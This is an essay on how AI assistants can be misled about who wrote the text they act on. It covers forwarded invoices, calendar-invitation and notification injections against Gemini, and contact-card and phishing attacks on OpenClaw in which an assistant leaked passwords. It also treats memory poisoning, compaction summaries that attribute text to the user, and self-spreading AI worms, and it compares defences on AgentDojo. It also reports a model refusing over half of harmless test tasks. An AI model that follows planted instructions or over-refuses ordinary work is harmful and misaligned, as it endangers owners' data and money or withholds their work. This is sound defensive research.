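A permanent ID identifies an account, but someone other than its owner may be using it. One failed attack in *Agents of Chaos* shows how hard this is to detect. A researcher emailed the assistants Doug and Mira from his own address, claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both refused to believe him. They asked Andy's Discord account for confirmation, and Andy replied that it was still him.

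They reached the right answer, but a thief in control of the account would have sent the same reply. The researcher also offered a photograph and answers to personal questions, but Doug rejected them because the researcher controlled that evidence. Rejecting them was sensible, but it would have left the real Andy with no way to regain control. Before an account is stolen, the owner has to arrange another way to prove their identity, such as a recovery code kept on paper.

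Phone numbers can also change hands legally, because carriers give abandoned numbers to new customers. The FCC set up a database that lets callers check whether a number may have been reassigned. If the roofer gives up his number, its next holder can call with a correct A-level attestation and match the owner's contact list. Approvals that expire after a year without contact would reduce this risk.

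A familiar voice is even weaker evidence of who is calling. Two days before New Hampshire's 2024 Democratic primary, Steve Kramer arranged robocalls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged people from voting. The calls showed the number of a local political operative who had no connection with Kramer. Lingo Telecom gave 3,978 of them an A-level attestation, relying on its customer's assurance about the numbers. Checking both the voice and the attestation would therefore not have exposed those calls as fake.

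The FCC imposed a $6 million penalty on Kramer, but federal authorities collected no penalties under the robocall and spoofing law in 2024. The FCC received 29,180 complaints about misleading caller ID that year, down from 57,075 in 2021. Complaints are a poor measure of successful impersonation, though, because people fooled by the most convincing impostors don't realize they have anything to report.

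### Which permissions each signal could support

An owner can choose permissions by asking what an impostor could do if the identity signal were wrong. For the assistant with the inbox, calendar and payment account, I would suggest something like this:

| Identity signal | What it shows | What it could support |
|---|---|---|
| A display name, a voice or a claim in the message | Almost nothing | No permissions beyond an anonymous stranger's |
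| An unsigned call, an ordinary text or an email that fails DMARC | A claimed number or address | Take a message or save a draft |
| A call with an A, or an email that passes DMARC, from a stranger | Probable control of a number or address | Offer a few free times |
| A permanent ID, or a verified number or address, that matches a contact | Probably the same account as before | Book or move an appointment |
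| The owner's login, with approval on a separate device | Probably the owner | Pay a bill, send a file or approve a new contact |

If a thief takes over the roofer's account, the owner may get a false appointment, which is annoying but easy to cancel. A payment needs the owner's approval no matter how strong the evidence is that the message came from the roofer's account.

Weak signals are still useful for limiting how often people write. If the software allows each verified number three messages a day, someone who wants to make 200 attempts in a day needs 67 numbers. This raises the attacker's costs without charging honest strangers anything.

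The assistant can also make forgery less useful by replying only to the contact details it already has. If someone forges the roofer's address and asks when the owner is free, the reply goes to the address in the owner's contacts, so the real roofer receives it, not the impostor. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* proposes a related check for phone calls, in which the caller must answer a challenge. Neither method stops someone who has taken over the roofer's account or phone, because that person would receive the reply or the challenge.

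When someone using a familiar name makes contact on a new channel, the assistant should give them only a stranger's permissions until the owner approves them through a channel the software already recognises. That rule would have stopped the second "Chris". Changes to the list of approved people need the strongest check, because someone who can make himself the owner no longer has to get around the other limits.

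## Does the sender tell you who wrote the text?

The roofer's email can pass every identity check and still contain a thief's account number. The address is his, nobody has taken over his account, and he sent the email himself. But the tile supplier wrote the invoice he forwarded, and someone else may have changed it before it reached him.

There are at least eight ways for an assistant to receive text that its apparent sender didn't write:

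| How the text arrives | Sender the software sees | Who may have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarded or quoted message | The person who forwarded it | The original writer, or anyone who edited the copy |
| Attachment | The person who attached it | Whoever made or last changed the file |
| Shared document | The person who shared it | Anyone who can edit it, now or later |
| Web page the owner asks for | The website | The publisher, an advertiser or a commenter |
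| Notification | An app on the owner's phone | Anyone who can message the owner through that app |
| Contact card | The person who passed it on, often the owner | Whoever filled in the card |
| Another assistant's output | That assistant's account | Anyone whose text that assistant has read |
| The assistant's own memory | The assistant | Anyone whose text was in the context when it saved the note |

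When the roofer forwards the invoice, his mail program copies the supplier's text into a new message, and his email provider signs that message as his. The line that names the supplier is then ordinary text that anyone could have typed. OpenClaw filters quoted text by sender, so its filter has the same limit. A shared document can also change after the owner has accepted it, as the outsider's "constitution" did in *Agents of Chaos*.

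The text may also be old. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes an assistant that searches its owner's mailbox for useful material while drafting an email, so any stored message may enter the context.

### Invitations and notifications that steered Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked assistants built on Google's Gemini. The attacker needed only the owner's email address to send an email or calendar invitation or share a document. Nothing happened until the owner asked an everyday question, such as what meetings were coming up. Gemini then read the invitation, and instructions in it could affect what Gemini did next.

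The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks, all on their own accounts. They got Gemini to delete calendar events, leak emails, open the windows of a connected apartment and start a Zoom video stream. They also scored a list of threats by the worst harm each could do and how easy it would be to carry out, and rated 73% as high to critical risks. That figure depends on their judgement of harm and difficulty, and doesn't measure how often an attack works.

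Nassi and colleagues told Google about their findings in February 2025. Before they published, Google added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers to detect injected text. The researchers estimated that such measures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

Yair's company later got around these defences with phone notifications. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (SafeBreach, 2026) explains that Gemini's voice assistant can read notifications aloud, so anyone able to send the owner a text or a WhatsApp message could put text into its context. The phone can identify which account sent each message, but an owner who is driving hears only what Gemini says about them. An attacker's message could get Gemini to read out an invented message and attribute it to a real contact. The attacker didn't need to know a contact's name, because Gemini could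 take one from another notification.

Google's newer defence appeared to allow a powerful action only if the owner's last reply fitted Gemini's last question. SafeBreach got Gemini to ask two questions at once, a harmless one that the owner heard and another that the owner couldn't hear or understand. The owner said yes to the harmless question, and the software treated that as approval of the other. SafeBreach used this to open windows, start a video call, save a false name for the owner in long-term memory, and schedule a daily reading of the owner's messages.

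The "yes" came from the owner, but it answered a question the attacker had written. A separate approval screen would have prevented this. SafeBreach reported the attacks in August 2025, and in November Google confirmed that an improved classifier stopped them.

### When the owner passes on the attack

Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes an attack that arrives in the owner's own message. Someone sends the owner a contact card and a reason to ask their assistant about it, such as looking up the person's business. The messaging app shows only the beginning of the contact's name, and the rest contains an instruction. When the owner shares the card, OpenClaw puts the whole name into the text of the owner's message.

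In the test, the assistant was running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It followed the instruction and ran a harmless program from the researchers' server. The attack also worked with contact files and the label on a shared location. It failed when the researchers hid the instruction in an image, probably because developers have trained models on many attacks of that kind.

Here too, the sender check correctly identified the sender as the owner, who has every permission. Since version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw has passed contact names and location labels to the model separately, marked as untrusted. Imperva found similar weaknesses in other assistants.

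Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) tested OpenClaw with ordinary emails from an impostor. One came from an outside Gmail account, claimed to be from a team lead called Dan, and asked for access to a company system during an emergency. The assistant found the passwords and keys in the mailbox and sent them. It also sent a list of 247 business customers to someone who said he was working from home. Both attacks worked even when the assistant's instructions told it to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests.

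In these tests the sender had written the text himself, so checking his address against Dan's real one would have exposed him. Varonis recommends limiting the data an assistant can reach according to the channel that started the task, so that an outside email gives access to less data than a message from the user. That limit would have protected the passwords, but it wouldn't have stopped the contact card, because the owner's own message started that task.

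### How a writer's name disappears

Permission intersection, the rule in Conflux, needs a record of everyone who influenced an action. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call such a record "no-laundering" if every document keeps the names of all the people who wrote the material it came from. If A(x) is the set of recorded writers of x, a new document made from two sources must satisfy:

A(first source) ∪ A(second source) ⊆ A(new document)

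In one example, Ava, whom the company trusts, copies an attacker's text into a new document, and the record names only Ava as its writer. The software may then allow an action that Ava has permission to take but the attacker doesn't. This can happen even if Ava is honest and just collecting notes.

Conflux's theorem assumes that the record meets this condition. When the assistant makes the copy, software can meet it by labeling the copy with the name of everyone whose text is in the context. Software can't meet it when Ava retypes a paragraph from a letter or pastes one from a program that keeps no record of writers. The roofer would cause the same problem if he typed the supplier's account number into his own message instead of forwarding the invoice.

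Conflux's refusal to act on text from unknown writers doesn't help here, because Ava's document has a recorded writer, but the record is wrong.

### False memories

An assistant's memory can carry a stranger's text into a conversation that the stranger has no other way to reach. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways for text to get there:

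- The text tells the assistant to remember something, and it does.
- The assistant has standing instructions to save anything relevant, and the text looks relevant.
- The software summarises a long conversation into memory, and the summary includes the text.
- The assistant turns a task it has finished into a reusable procedure, including a step that came from the text.

The researchers tested OpenClaw and a similar assistant called Hermes on 3,240 cases. In each case, the assistant did an ordinary task that involved a document, email or web page with planted text. The researchers then checked whether the planted text had reached the assistant's memory. If it had, they started a new session, asked a related question, and checked whether the planted text influenced the answer.

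| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text reached memory | 34% | 67% |
| Saved text influenced the later session | 17% | 65% |
| Both happened | about 5% | about 43% |

The last row comes from multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results. Hermes did worse partly because it saves to memory more readily. It also loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw's assistant has to search for an entry before that entry can affect anything. These features also make Hermes better at remembering what its owner wants, so an assistant without them is better protected but more forgetful.

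Some of the planted text contained no instructions. In one example, a document about a network states that users normally re-enter their passwords at a certain web address. An assistant that saves this as a fact may later send its owner there. The best of four injection detectors caught 84% of the attacks with explicit commands or similar signs, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information. Retraining that detector on memory attacks didn't help.

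Dash and colleagues tested only one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and for emails and web pages they gave it the planted text directly instead of having it fetch the text with a tool. The rates could differ in a real inbox. *MemPoison* (2026) found a comparable problem in ten other agents, where planted memories corrupted 55% to 67% of responses. Checking entries before saving them reduced this to between 18% and 27%, depending on the check.

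### Summaries that pass for the owner's words

When a conversation gets too long for the model, the software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding assistants, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user.

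This undermines systems like Progent, which write a policy from the user's request and block everything outside it. After compaction, such a system may read a summary of everybody's text as if the user had written it. To measure the effect, Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new policy for each request. (A policy fixed at the first request let the assistant complete the second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60.) One test went like this:

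1. The user gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
2. The notice, which an attacker wrote, lists a different account number as plain data.
3. The software compacts the conversation.
4. The user asks the assistant to pay this month's rent.

When Progent wrote its policy from the summary, the policy allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. When Progent used only the user's own words, the policy never allowed the payment. An assistant acting under policies written from the summary paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

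Better summaries won't solve this. Strong models marked injected instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they seldom marked an account number written as plain data. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any system that has only the text to go on. Let *g* be the chance that it accepts a value from a genuine record, and *f* the chance that it accepts one from a forged record:

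g − f ≤ TV

TV is the total variation distance between what the system reads in the genuine case and in the forged case. It's 0 if nobody could tell the two apart and 1 if they never look alike. An attacker who perfectly copies the style of genuine notices reduces it to 0, and the system then accepts forged account numbers exactly as often as genuine ones. The earlier proof about the roofer's and the neighbour's identical messages is the extreme case of this limit.

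Their solution gives the assistant and the policy writer different inputs. The software tags each of the user's messages cryptographically when it arrives and keeps it word for word through compaction. Before Progent writes a policy, the software checks that no message is missing, altered or out of order, and gives Progent only the user's messages. If a check fails, the assistant gets no permissions. The assistant still reads the summary, but no attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked runs. The checks took less than half a millisecond per request.

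Two gaps remain. The software treats anything the user pastes into a message as the user's own words, so a contact card in that message could still influence the policy. Also, if the user says "pay whatever the invoice says", the account number has to come from the invoice, and the limit on telling forged text from genuine text still applies there.

A summary can also misattribute text without an attack. Fei and colleagues mention a Codex user who reported that a summary had presented the assistant's own plan as the user's authorisation. Since October 15, 2026, the reviewer that checks Codex's actions has attributed summaries to the assistant.

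### Messages that spread from contact to contact

In 1999 the Melissa virus spread through Word documents emailed to the first 50 entries in each victim's address book. The next year, ILOVEYOU spread to victims' email contacts and infected tens of millions of computers. People were more likely to open these attachments because they came from someone they knew.

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a worm for AI email assistants and called it Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988. It spreads through an email containing text that makes a model repeat that text in its reply, together with private details from the mailbox. An assistant stores the email, retrieves it later while drafting a reply, and sends a copy to the next person without anyone having to click on anything.

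The researchers ran Morris II only in a laboratory, on an email program they had written. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives figures from a later version of the study, which used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one setup, about one in five messages from an infected assistant compromised another assistant. The study shows that such a worm could work but doesn't report one spreading on public email.

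Whether a worm takes off depends on how many people each infected assistant writes to. If it writes to *k* new people, a share *s* of them use a vulnerable assistant, and each message to one of those succeeds with probability *q*, the number of infections grows when:

k × s × q > 1

If each infected assistant emailed the worm to 50 people, as Melissa did, and one in five attempts on a vulnerable assistant succeeded, it would infect ten more assistants if every recipient had a vulnerable one. If only one recipient in 20 had one, it would infect an average of 0.5, and the worm would die out. The danger therefore increases as more people use the same few assistants.

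*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm on unmodified copies of OpenClaw in a private network. A message from one assistant persuaded another to save instructions in a file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. The second assistant then passed the instructions on. Across five models and 2,250 trials, 63% of attacks succeeded, and the worm spread through up to five assistants in a row. It weakened mainly because models reworded the message as they passed it on.

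That weakness may not last. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) used models to develop messages that keep their effect after being summarised and paraphrased. The messages spread through three steps across different agent systems.

OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the worm completely in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but the controls that would keep it from spreading were not turned on in any of the real installations whose settings they examined.

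A worm like this defeats most of the checks that depend on the sender. If it infects the roofer's assistant, the owner receives an email from the roofer's real address, even though no thief has logged in to the roofer's account. The message passes the allowlist, and there is no fee because the roofer is a contact. Permission intersection would still limit the damage to actions the roofer's messages are allowed to trigger, such as booking a false appointment. But if those actions include sending him times when the owner is free, the reply could spread the worm, so the software also has to control what the assistant copies into its replies.

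### What each remedy assumes

Carrying every writer's name through each copy assumes that the software sees all the copying. That is realistic for one assistant's memory or a company's own document system, but much less so for email between people who use different programs. The software also has to record the names when it first saves the text. Fei and colleagues cite a proof by Louck that no defence based on a memory's content or history is reliable once someone has laundered the text.

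The names also have to affect what the assistant can do. *The Price of Safety* (2026) notes that assistants usually retrieve memories by similarity to the question, without considering whether they are trustworthy. A label that only the model reads can influence the assistant but doesn't restrict its tools. With OpenClaw's fix for contact cards, for example, the assistant still has all the owner's tools while it reads the card.

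Software can treat text of unknown origin as untrusted without a complete record of origins, as long as it can detect where the text of known origin ends. In the roofer's email, it could give a contact's permissions to the note he typed and a stranger's permissions to the attachment, but the assistant would have to process the two in separate runs. If the roofer copied an account number into his note by hand, the software would still treat it as his.

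The remaining option is to have a trusted step check and approve the data. Zha and Wang let an entry into trusted memory only if it has a fixed type and passes a check, and keep free-form summaries out. An assistant could save "appointment, Tuesday, 3 p.m." but not a paragraph about the appointment. They also remove powerful permissions after the assistant reads outside text. They prove that a worm can't keep spreading through saved files if the software enforces these rules and keeps its labels on tainted text.

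A fixed format stops the worm but, like CaMeL, doesn't stop a false account number. The account number has to be checked against information that didn't come from the invoice, for example by calling the supplier on a phone number from an earlier bill.

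## What do strict limits cost in useful work?

A phone call to the supplier is worth making to protect an $800 payment, but strict limits also interrupt much smaller jobs. Whenever a stranger's text might have influenced an action, the software refuses it or asks the owner about it. This happens more often the longer an assistant works without starting afresh.

### Why restrictions build up

Suppose the assistant reads a stranger's meeting request at nine. At ten, the owner asks it to book a dentist's appointment. The permission table forbids bookings while a stranger's words are in the assistant's context, so the software refuses, even though the meeting request has nothing to do with the dentist. Everything the assistant has written since nine, including its notes and drafts, carries the same restriction.

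Let *s* be the share of items the assistant reads that come from people who lack a certain permission. If the items arrive independently, the chance that the assistant still has the permission after *n* items is:

(1 − s)ⁿ

If each item an assistant reads has a one-in-five chance of coming from someone the owner doesn't trust, the chance that the assistant still has its full permissions is 33% after five items, 11% after ten and about 1% after twenty. By the end of a long session, it can do little more than the owner would let anyone ask it to do. Starting a new session restores the permissions, but the assistant no longer has the context of the earlier work, and loading the old notes brings the restrictions back.

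*Kairos* (2026) describes a system of the same name that holds a doubtful action while a second model decides whether the owner's request covers it. The system avoids carrying every label forward, because that would hold up nearly all actions after the first untrusted text. In a test with open-ended tasks, those that continued past one held action were completed at 90% of their usual rate, and those that continued past two or more were completed at 62%. Holds recur partly because each release covers a single action, so the system also holds the next action that uses the same address or account number.

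### How AgentDojo scores an assistant

Most of the published figures come from AgentDojo. It has 97 tasks in four simulated settings: 40 involve email, calendars and files, 21 use Slack, 20 concern travel and 16 concern banking. Each setting also has a list of attackers' goals, such as sending somebody a malicious link. Testers pair every task with every goal in the same setting, and plant the attacker's instructions in something the assistant will read. Version 1.2.2 has 14 goals for the office tasks, 5 for Slack, 7 for travel and 9 for banking, so a full test has:

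40 × 14 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 949 attacked runs

After each run, code checks whether the assistant finished the owner's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Testers also run the 97 tasks without any attack to see how many the assistant completes.

AgentDojo's automatic scoring makes some mistakes. Costa and colleagues reviewed 160 attacks recorded as successful against an assistant with no policy checks and accepted only 152 as successes. In other runs, AgentDojo counted an attack as successful even though the software blocked the harmful action.

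They also sorted the tasks by how much the assistant needs to know about the text it handles. Their percentages work out as follows:

- In 26 tasks, it can pass the text along without reading it.
- In 51 tasks, a separate model has to read or summarise the text, but the main model can plan the steps without seeing it.
- In 20 tasks, the text determines what to do next. Sixteen of these are in banking and Slack, where a task may be to open a file and follow its instructions.

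A strict rule should cause the most trouble in the last group, because it can't let the assistant follow the file without also letting the file's writer direct it.

### What the published tests found

Costa and colleagues tested the blunt rule, under which an assistant loses its consequential tools once it has read untrusted text. With GPT-4o and no attacks, their assistant completed an average of about 82% of the 97 tasks without restrictions and about 41% under the blunt rule. Fides, which hides untrusted text in variables, completed 52%.

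The blunt rule cut the share of tasks completed in Slack from 93% to 20%. It did not lower the share in travel, because the policy let many travel tools run after untrusted text entered the context, as long as they leaked nothing private.

*Kairos* compared several defences in one test setup with GPT-4.1. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with newer models, using teams of agents that pass work to each other. The table combines these results with those for Fides and *SPA*. Each pair of figures gives the result without the defence, then with it.

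| Defence | Source | Model | Tasks completed | Successful attacks | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | *Kairos* | GPT-4.1 | 82.7% → 38.0% | 47.0% → 0.2% | About 2.8 times the input |
| Progent | *Kairos* | GPT-4.1 | 82.7% → 78.2% | 47.0% → 11.5% | – |
| Kairos | *Kairos* | GPT-4.1 | 82.7% → 85.1% | 47.0% → 2.7% | 17.7% more tokens |
| Fides | Costa and colleagues | GPT-4o | 82% → 52% | 152 → 0 attacks | About 2.6 times the price |
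| SPA's integrity checks | *SPA* | GPT-5.4 nano | 53.0% → 29.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% | – |
| CaMeL, in agent teams | Peters-Gill and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% → 67.0% | 1.5% → 0.0% | – |
| CaMeL, in agent teams | Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 87.5% → 82.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% | – |

When the testers removed Kairos's second model and refused every doubtful action, the share of tasks completed fell by about half, from 85.1% to 42.7%. Security against the tested attacks did not measurably improve.

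Attackers who optimised their messages against Kairos did better, succeeding 8.8% of the time. The attacks that still worked were on tasks where the owner had told the assistant to follow a document, and the second model mistook the attacker's instructions in that document for the owner's wishes.

The computing cost matters less than the refusals. By the estimates in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, an AgentDojo task on GPT-4o cost about 0.8 cents with a simple label check and 2.1 cents with Fides. Both are far less than the 50 cents an owner might save by not having to handle a message. People may mind the wait more than the cost. *Agent-Sentry* measured 26.6 seconds per run for CaMeL, about six times as long as Progent took.

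### Why the figures are hard to compare

The same defence can get very different scores in different papers. CaMeL completed 38.0% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks in *Kairos*, but 29 of 97, or 29.9%, in *SecureClaw* (2026). *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports 48% for CaMeL using GPT-4o-mini. Attacks on Progent succeeded 11.5% of the time in *Kairos* and 3.8% of the time in *SecureClaw*. Each of the three papers presents its own defence and finds that this defence balances security and usefulness better than its rivals.

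The starting points differ too. SPA's 53.0% figure is for an assistant that already fixes its plan before reading anything, so the fall to 29.0% doesn't include any performance already lost to that restriction. Kairos's small gain over the unprotected assistant is about two tasks in a single run, which could easily be chance.

*Kairos* also counted every action that needed a person's approval as refused. This puts Progent at a disadvantage, because it is designed to ask the user before it expands a policy.

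GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models that follow planted instructions far more often than recent ones do. The same attacks almost never worked on the two newest models in the table, even without CaMeL, so the defence had little to prevent. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score may only mean that AgentDojo's attacks are weak. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in their version of AgentDojo, perhaps because it recognised the setting as a security test, so its task scores there are unreliable. The table therefore takes both models' completion figures from a different benchmark, AssetOpsBench, which consists of questions about industrial equipment.

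Better planning in newer models may recover some of the lost work, since GPT-5.5 lost only about five percentage points with CaMeL. But Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any security policies, so their figures include the work lost by committing to a plan in advance but not the work lost to rules such as "pay only known accounts". Most of the failures came from tasks where the assistant discovered partway through that it needed another step. Sometimes the mistake was less obvious, as when an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar, and the fixed plan continued unchanged.

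AgentDojo may also understate how much useful work strict defences prevent in daily use. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, an assistant protected by Progent completed 6.7% of tasks, compared with 53.3% for the unprotected assistant, according to results quoted in *Kairos*. CaMeL couldn't be tested on AgentDyn because it has to write its whole program before the task begins.

AgentDojo also doesn't test whether restrictions build up over time, because each task starts with an empty memory. *SPA* addresses this by splitting the tasks into two to five successive requests. Its integrity checks cut the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%, about the same proportional loss as with single requests. The restrictions didn't visibly accumulate over those few requests. But SPA hides stored text from its planner, and the memory was cleared after each task, so an assistant that keeps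 notes for months could fare much worse.

### Acting before reading

An assistant can avoid some refusals by changing the order of its work. Suppose the owner asks it to answer the morning's email and pay the roofer a $200 deposit, using an account number the owner has already saved. If the assistant pays first, while its context holds only the owner's words, it can do both jobs. Opening the inbox first would bring strangers' messages into its context, and the limits would then block the payment.

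Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this exposure planning. In their example, writer A may cause action a₁ and writer B may cause action a₂, but neither may cause the other's action. The owner's task needs a₁ based on A's document and a₂ based on B's. The permitted actions depend on whose text the assistant has read:

- Permitted({A}) = {a₁}
- Permitted({B}) = {a₂}
- Permitted({A, B}) = ∅

An assistant that begins by reading both documents can do neither action. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose that it read A's document, carry out a₁, then read B's document and carry out a₂. But under their rule, A's name is still on the record when the assistant reaches the second action, so changing the order allows only a₁. To carry out a₂, the assistant has to read B's document in a separate run that has never included A's text, which their design also allows.

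Reordering the steps doesn't help if one action needs both documents. In the even simpler case of the roofer's invoice, the assistant can't pay because reading the text that contains the account number blocks the payment.

To plan, the assistant also needs some idea of what a message contains before opening it. A verified sender's address is fairly safe to use, but a subject line isn't, because whoever sent the message wrote that too.

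### Reading in a separate session

The software could open each stranger's email in its own session and, like Fides, pass only a short answer back to the main one. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information. If the owner has 16 possible half-hour slots on each of five days, a choice among them carries about 6.3 bits:

log₂(16 × 5) ≈ 6.3

Costa and colleagues rank answers by how much information they can carry, from yes or no, to a choice from a list, to free text. A policy could then let the assistant book a meeting after receiving a slot number, but not after a paragraph. They didn't use these restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests, so their scores don't show how much useful work the method would recover.

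As with CaMeL, a fixed format doesn't stop a false account number, so this method works better for meeting times than for bank details.

The software must also keep the answer separate from instructions when passing it on. Peters-Gill and colleagues show how an attack can succeed against three agents that each use CaMeL. A user asks the team to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetches the data, which contains an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. A coordinating agent never reads the data, but inserts the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the whole request as its user's words and sends the email. The attack fails if the coordinator passes the summary as a separate value that the messaging agent's planning model can't read.

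### Fewer questions for the owner

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that strict defences are unfairly compared with an unprotected assistant that testers allow to do anything without asking. A careful owner would want that assistant to ask before every consequential action. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, can read files without approval in the programming tool Visual Studio Code, but needs approval for other tool calls. If the software can prove that an action follows the policy, the assistant doesn't have to ask.

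The paper's new system, Prudentia, adds planning to Fides. It tells the main model which tools will need approval and what opening hidden text will cost. Before opening any, the model must explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it expects to make next. These are the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5:

| Assistant | Tasks done with no approvals | With at most one each | With no limit | Approvals over all completed tasks |
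|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Simple label check | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Strict limits increase the work an assistant can do unattended if it would otherwise ask for approval every time. Prudentia completed more than twice as many tasks without approval as the assistant that always asked, though it used more computing, at about 4.6 cents per task on GPT-4o. An owner who would otherwise let the model act without asking gains security from Prudentia, but the assistant becomes no more independent.

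Some of the improvement comes from asking the owner to endorse a whole message instead of approving each action. If a friend's email lists ten tasks that each need a consequential action, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the endorsement also covers any instruction hidden in the email, so the owner has to read all of it carefully. Approving actions one at a time is safer when the owner can't tell who wrote every part.

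### Whether the owner would notice a bad request

Those results assume that the owner approves every legitimate request and stops every malicious one. No real owners took part, so the figures show how often owners would be prompted but not how well they would respond. The paper cites earlier research on the habit of approving prompts without reading them, which it calls confirmation fatigue.

The Kairos test shows why this could easily happen. In runs without attacks, its policy released 83% of actions automatically, and the second model approved all but one of the rest. An owner answering the same questions would have learned that the right answer was nearly always yes.

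Fewer approval requests would make a malicious one easier to notice. Based on the table, for an owner who assigns 20 tasks a day, the assistant that always asks would make about 15 requests a day and Prudentia about two. If one malicious request arrived every two months, it would be among about 900 harmless ones with the assistant that always asks and about 110 with Prudentia, which is still a lot to read closely.

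Google added confirmations to Gemini, which help only if people read them. Claude Code takes the opposite approach by using a classifier, which can make the wrong decision without the owner ever seeing the request.

### The four messages under all five views

The table compares the views on the same morning's messages. In this example, the owner has told the assistant to pay the invoice and arrange meetings, and the assistant reads everything in one session. The sender check controls only who can start the assistant, as in OpenClaw's default settings. Strangers pay a small charge under the third view, but contacts and subscribed newsletters don't.

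| Message | Check the sender | Least trusted writer | Make writing costly | Attach permission to the request | Leave it to the model or user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger asks for a meeting | Done: offers times | Done: offers times | Done if the stranger pays | Done: offers times | Done if the model thinks it's genuine |
| Roofer forwards a genuine invoice | Done: pays it | Refused | Done: pays it | Done, or sent for approval if the account is new | Sent for approval |
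| The same invoice with a thief's account number | Done: pays the thief | Refused | Done: pays the thief | Sent for approval, or done if the policy trusts invoices | Sent for approval |
| Newsletter asks for a bank statement | Done if it fools the model | Refused | Done if it fools the model | Refused | Refused by the model, or sent for approval if it is fooled |
| Owner orders the payment and meetings | Both done | Only the meetings | Both done | Both done, unless the payment needs approval | Meetings done, payment sent for approval |

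The views mostly agree about the stranger, because an attacker gains little from knowing a few free times. If a stricter sender check also removed unknown senders' emails from the inbox search, the stranger would get no answer, but the newsletter might be removed too.

The five views differ more on the newsletter. Under the second and fourth, ordinary code stops the attack whatever the model does. Under the first and third, the owner's file is safe only if the model ignores the hidden paragraph. Under the fifth, the owner could still stop the attack if the model followed the hidden paragraph, because the email would need the owner's approval.

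The limits differ most on the invoice. The sender check and the charge let both the genuine and the altered invoice through, while permission intersection blocks both. A rule that accepts only known account numbers can distinguish them if the owner has paid the supplier before. If the supplier is new, the approval requests for the two invoices would differ only in the account number, and the owner would not have seen either number before.
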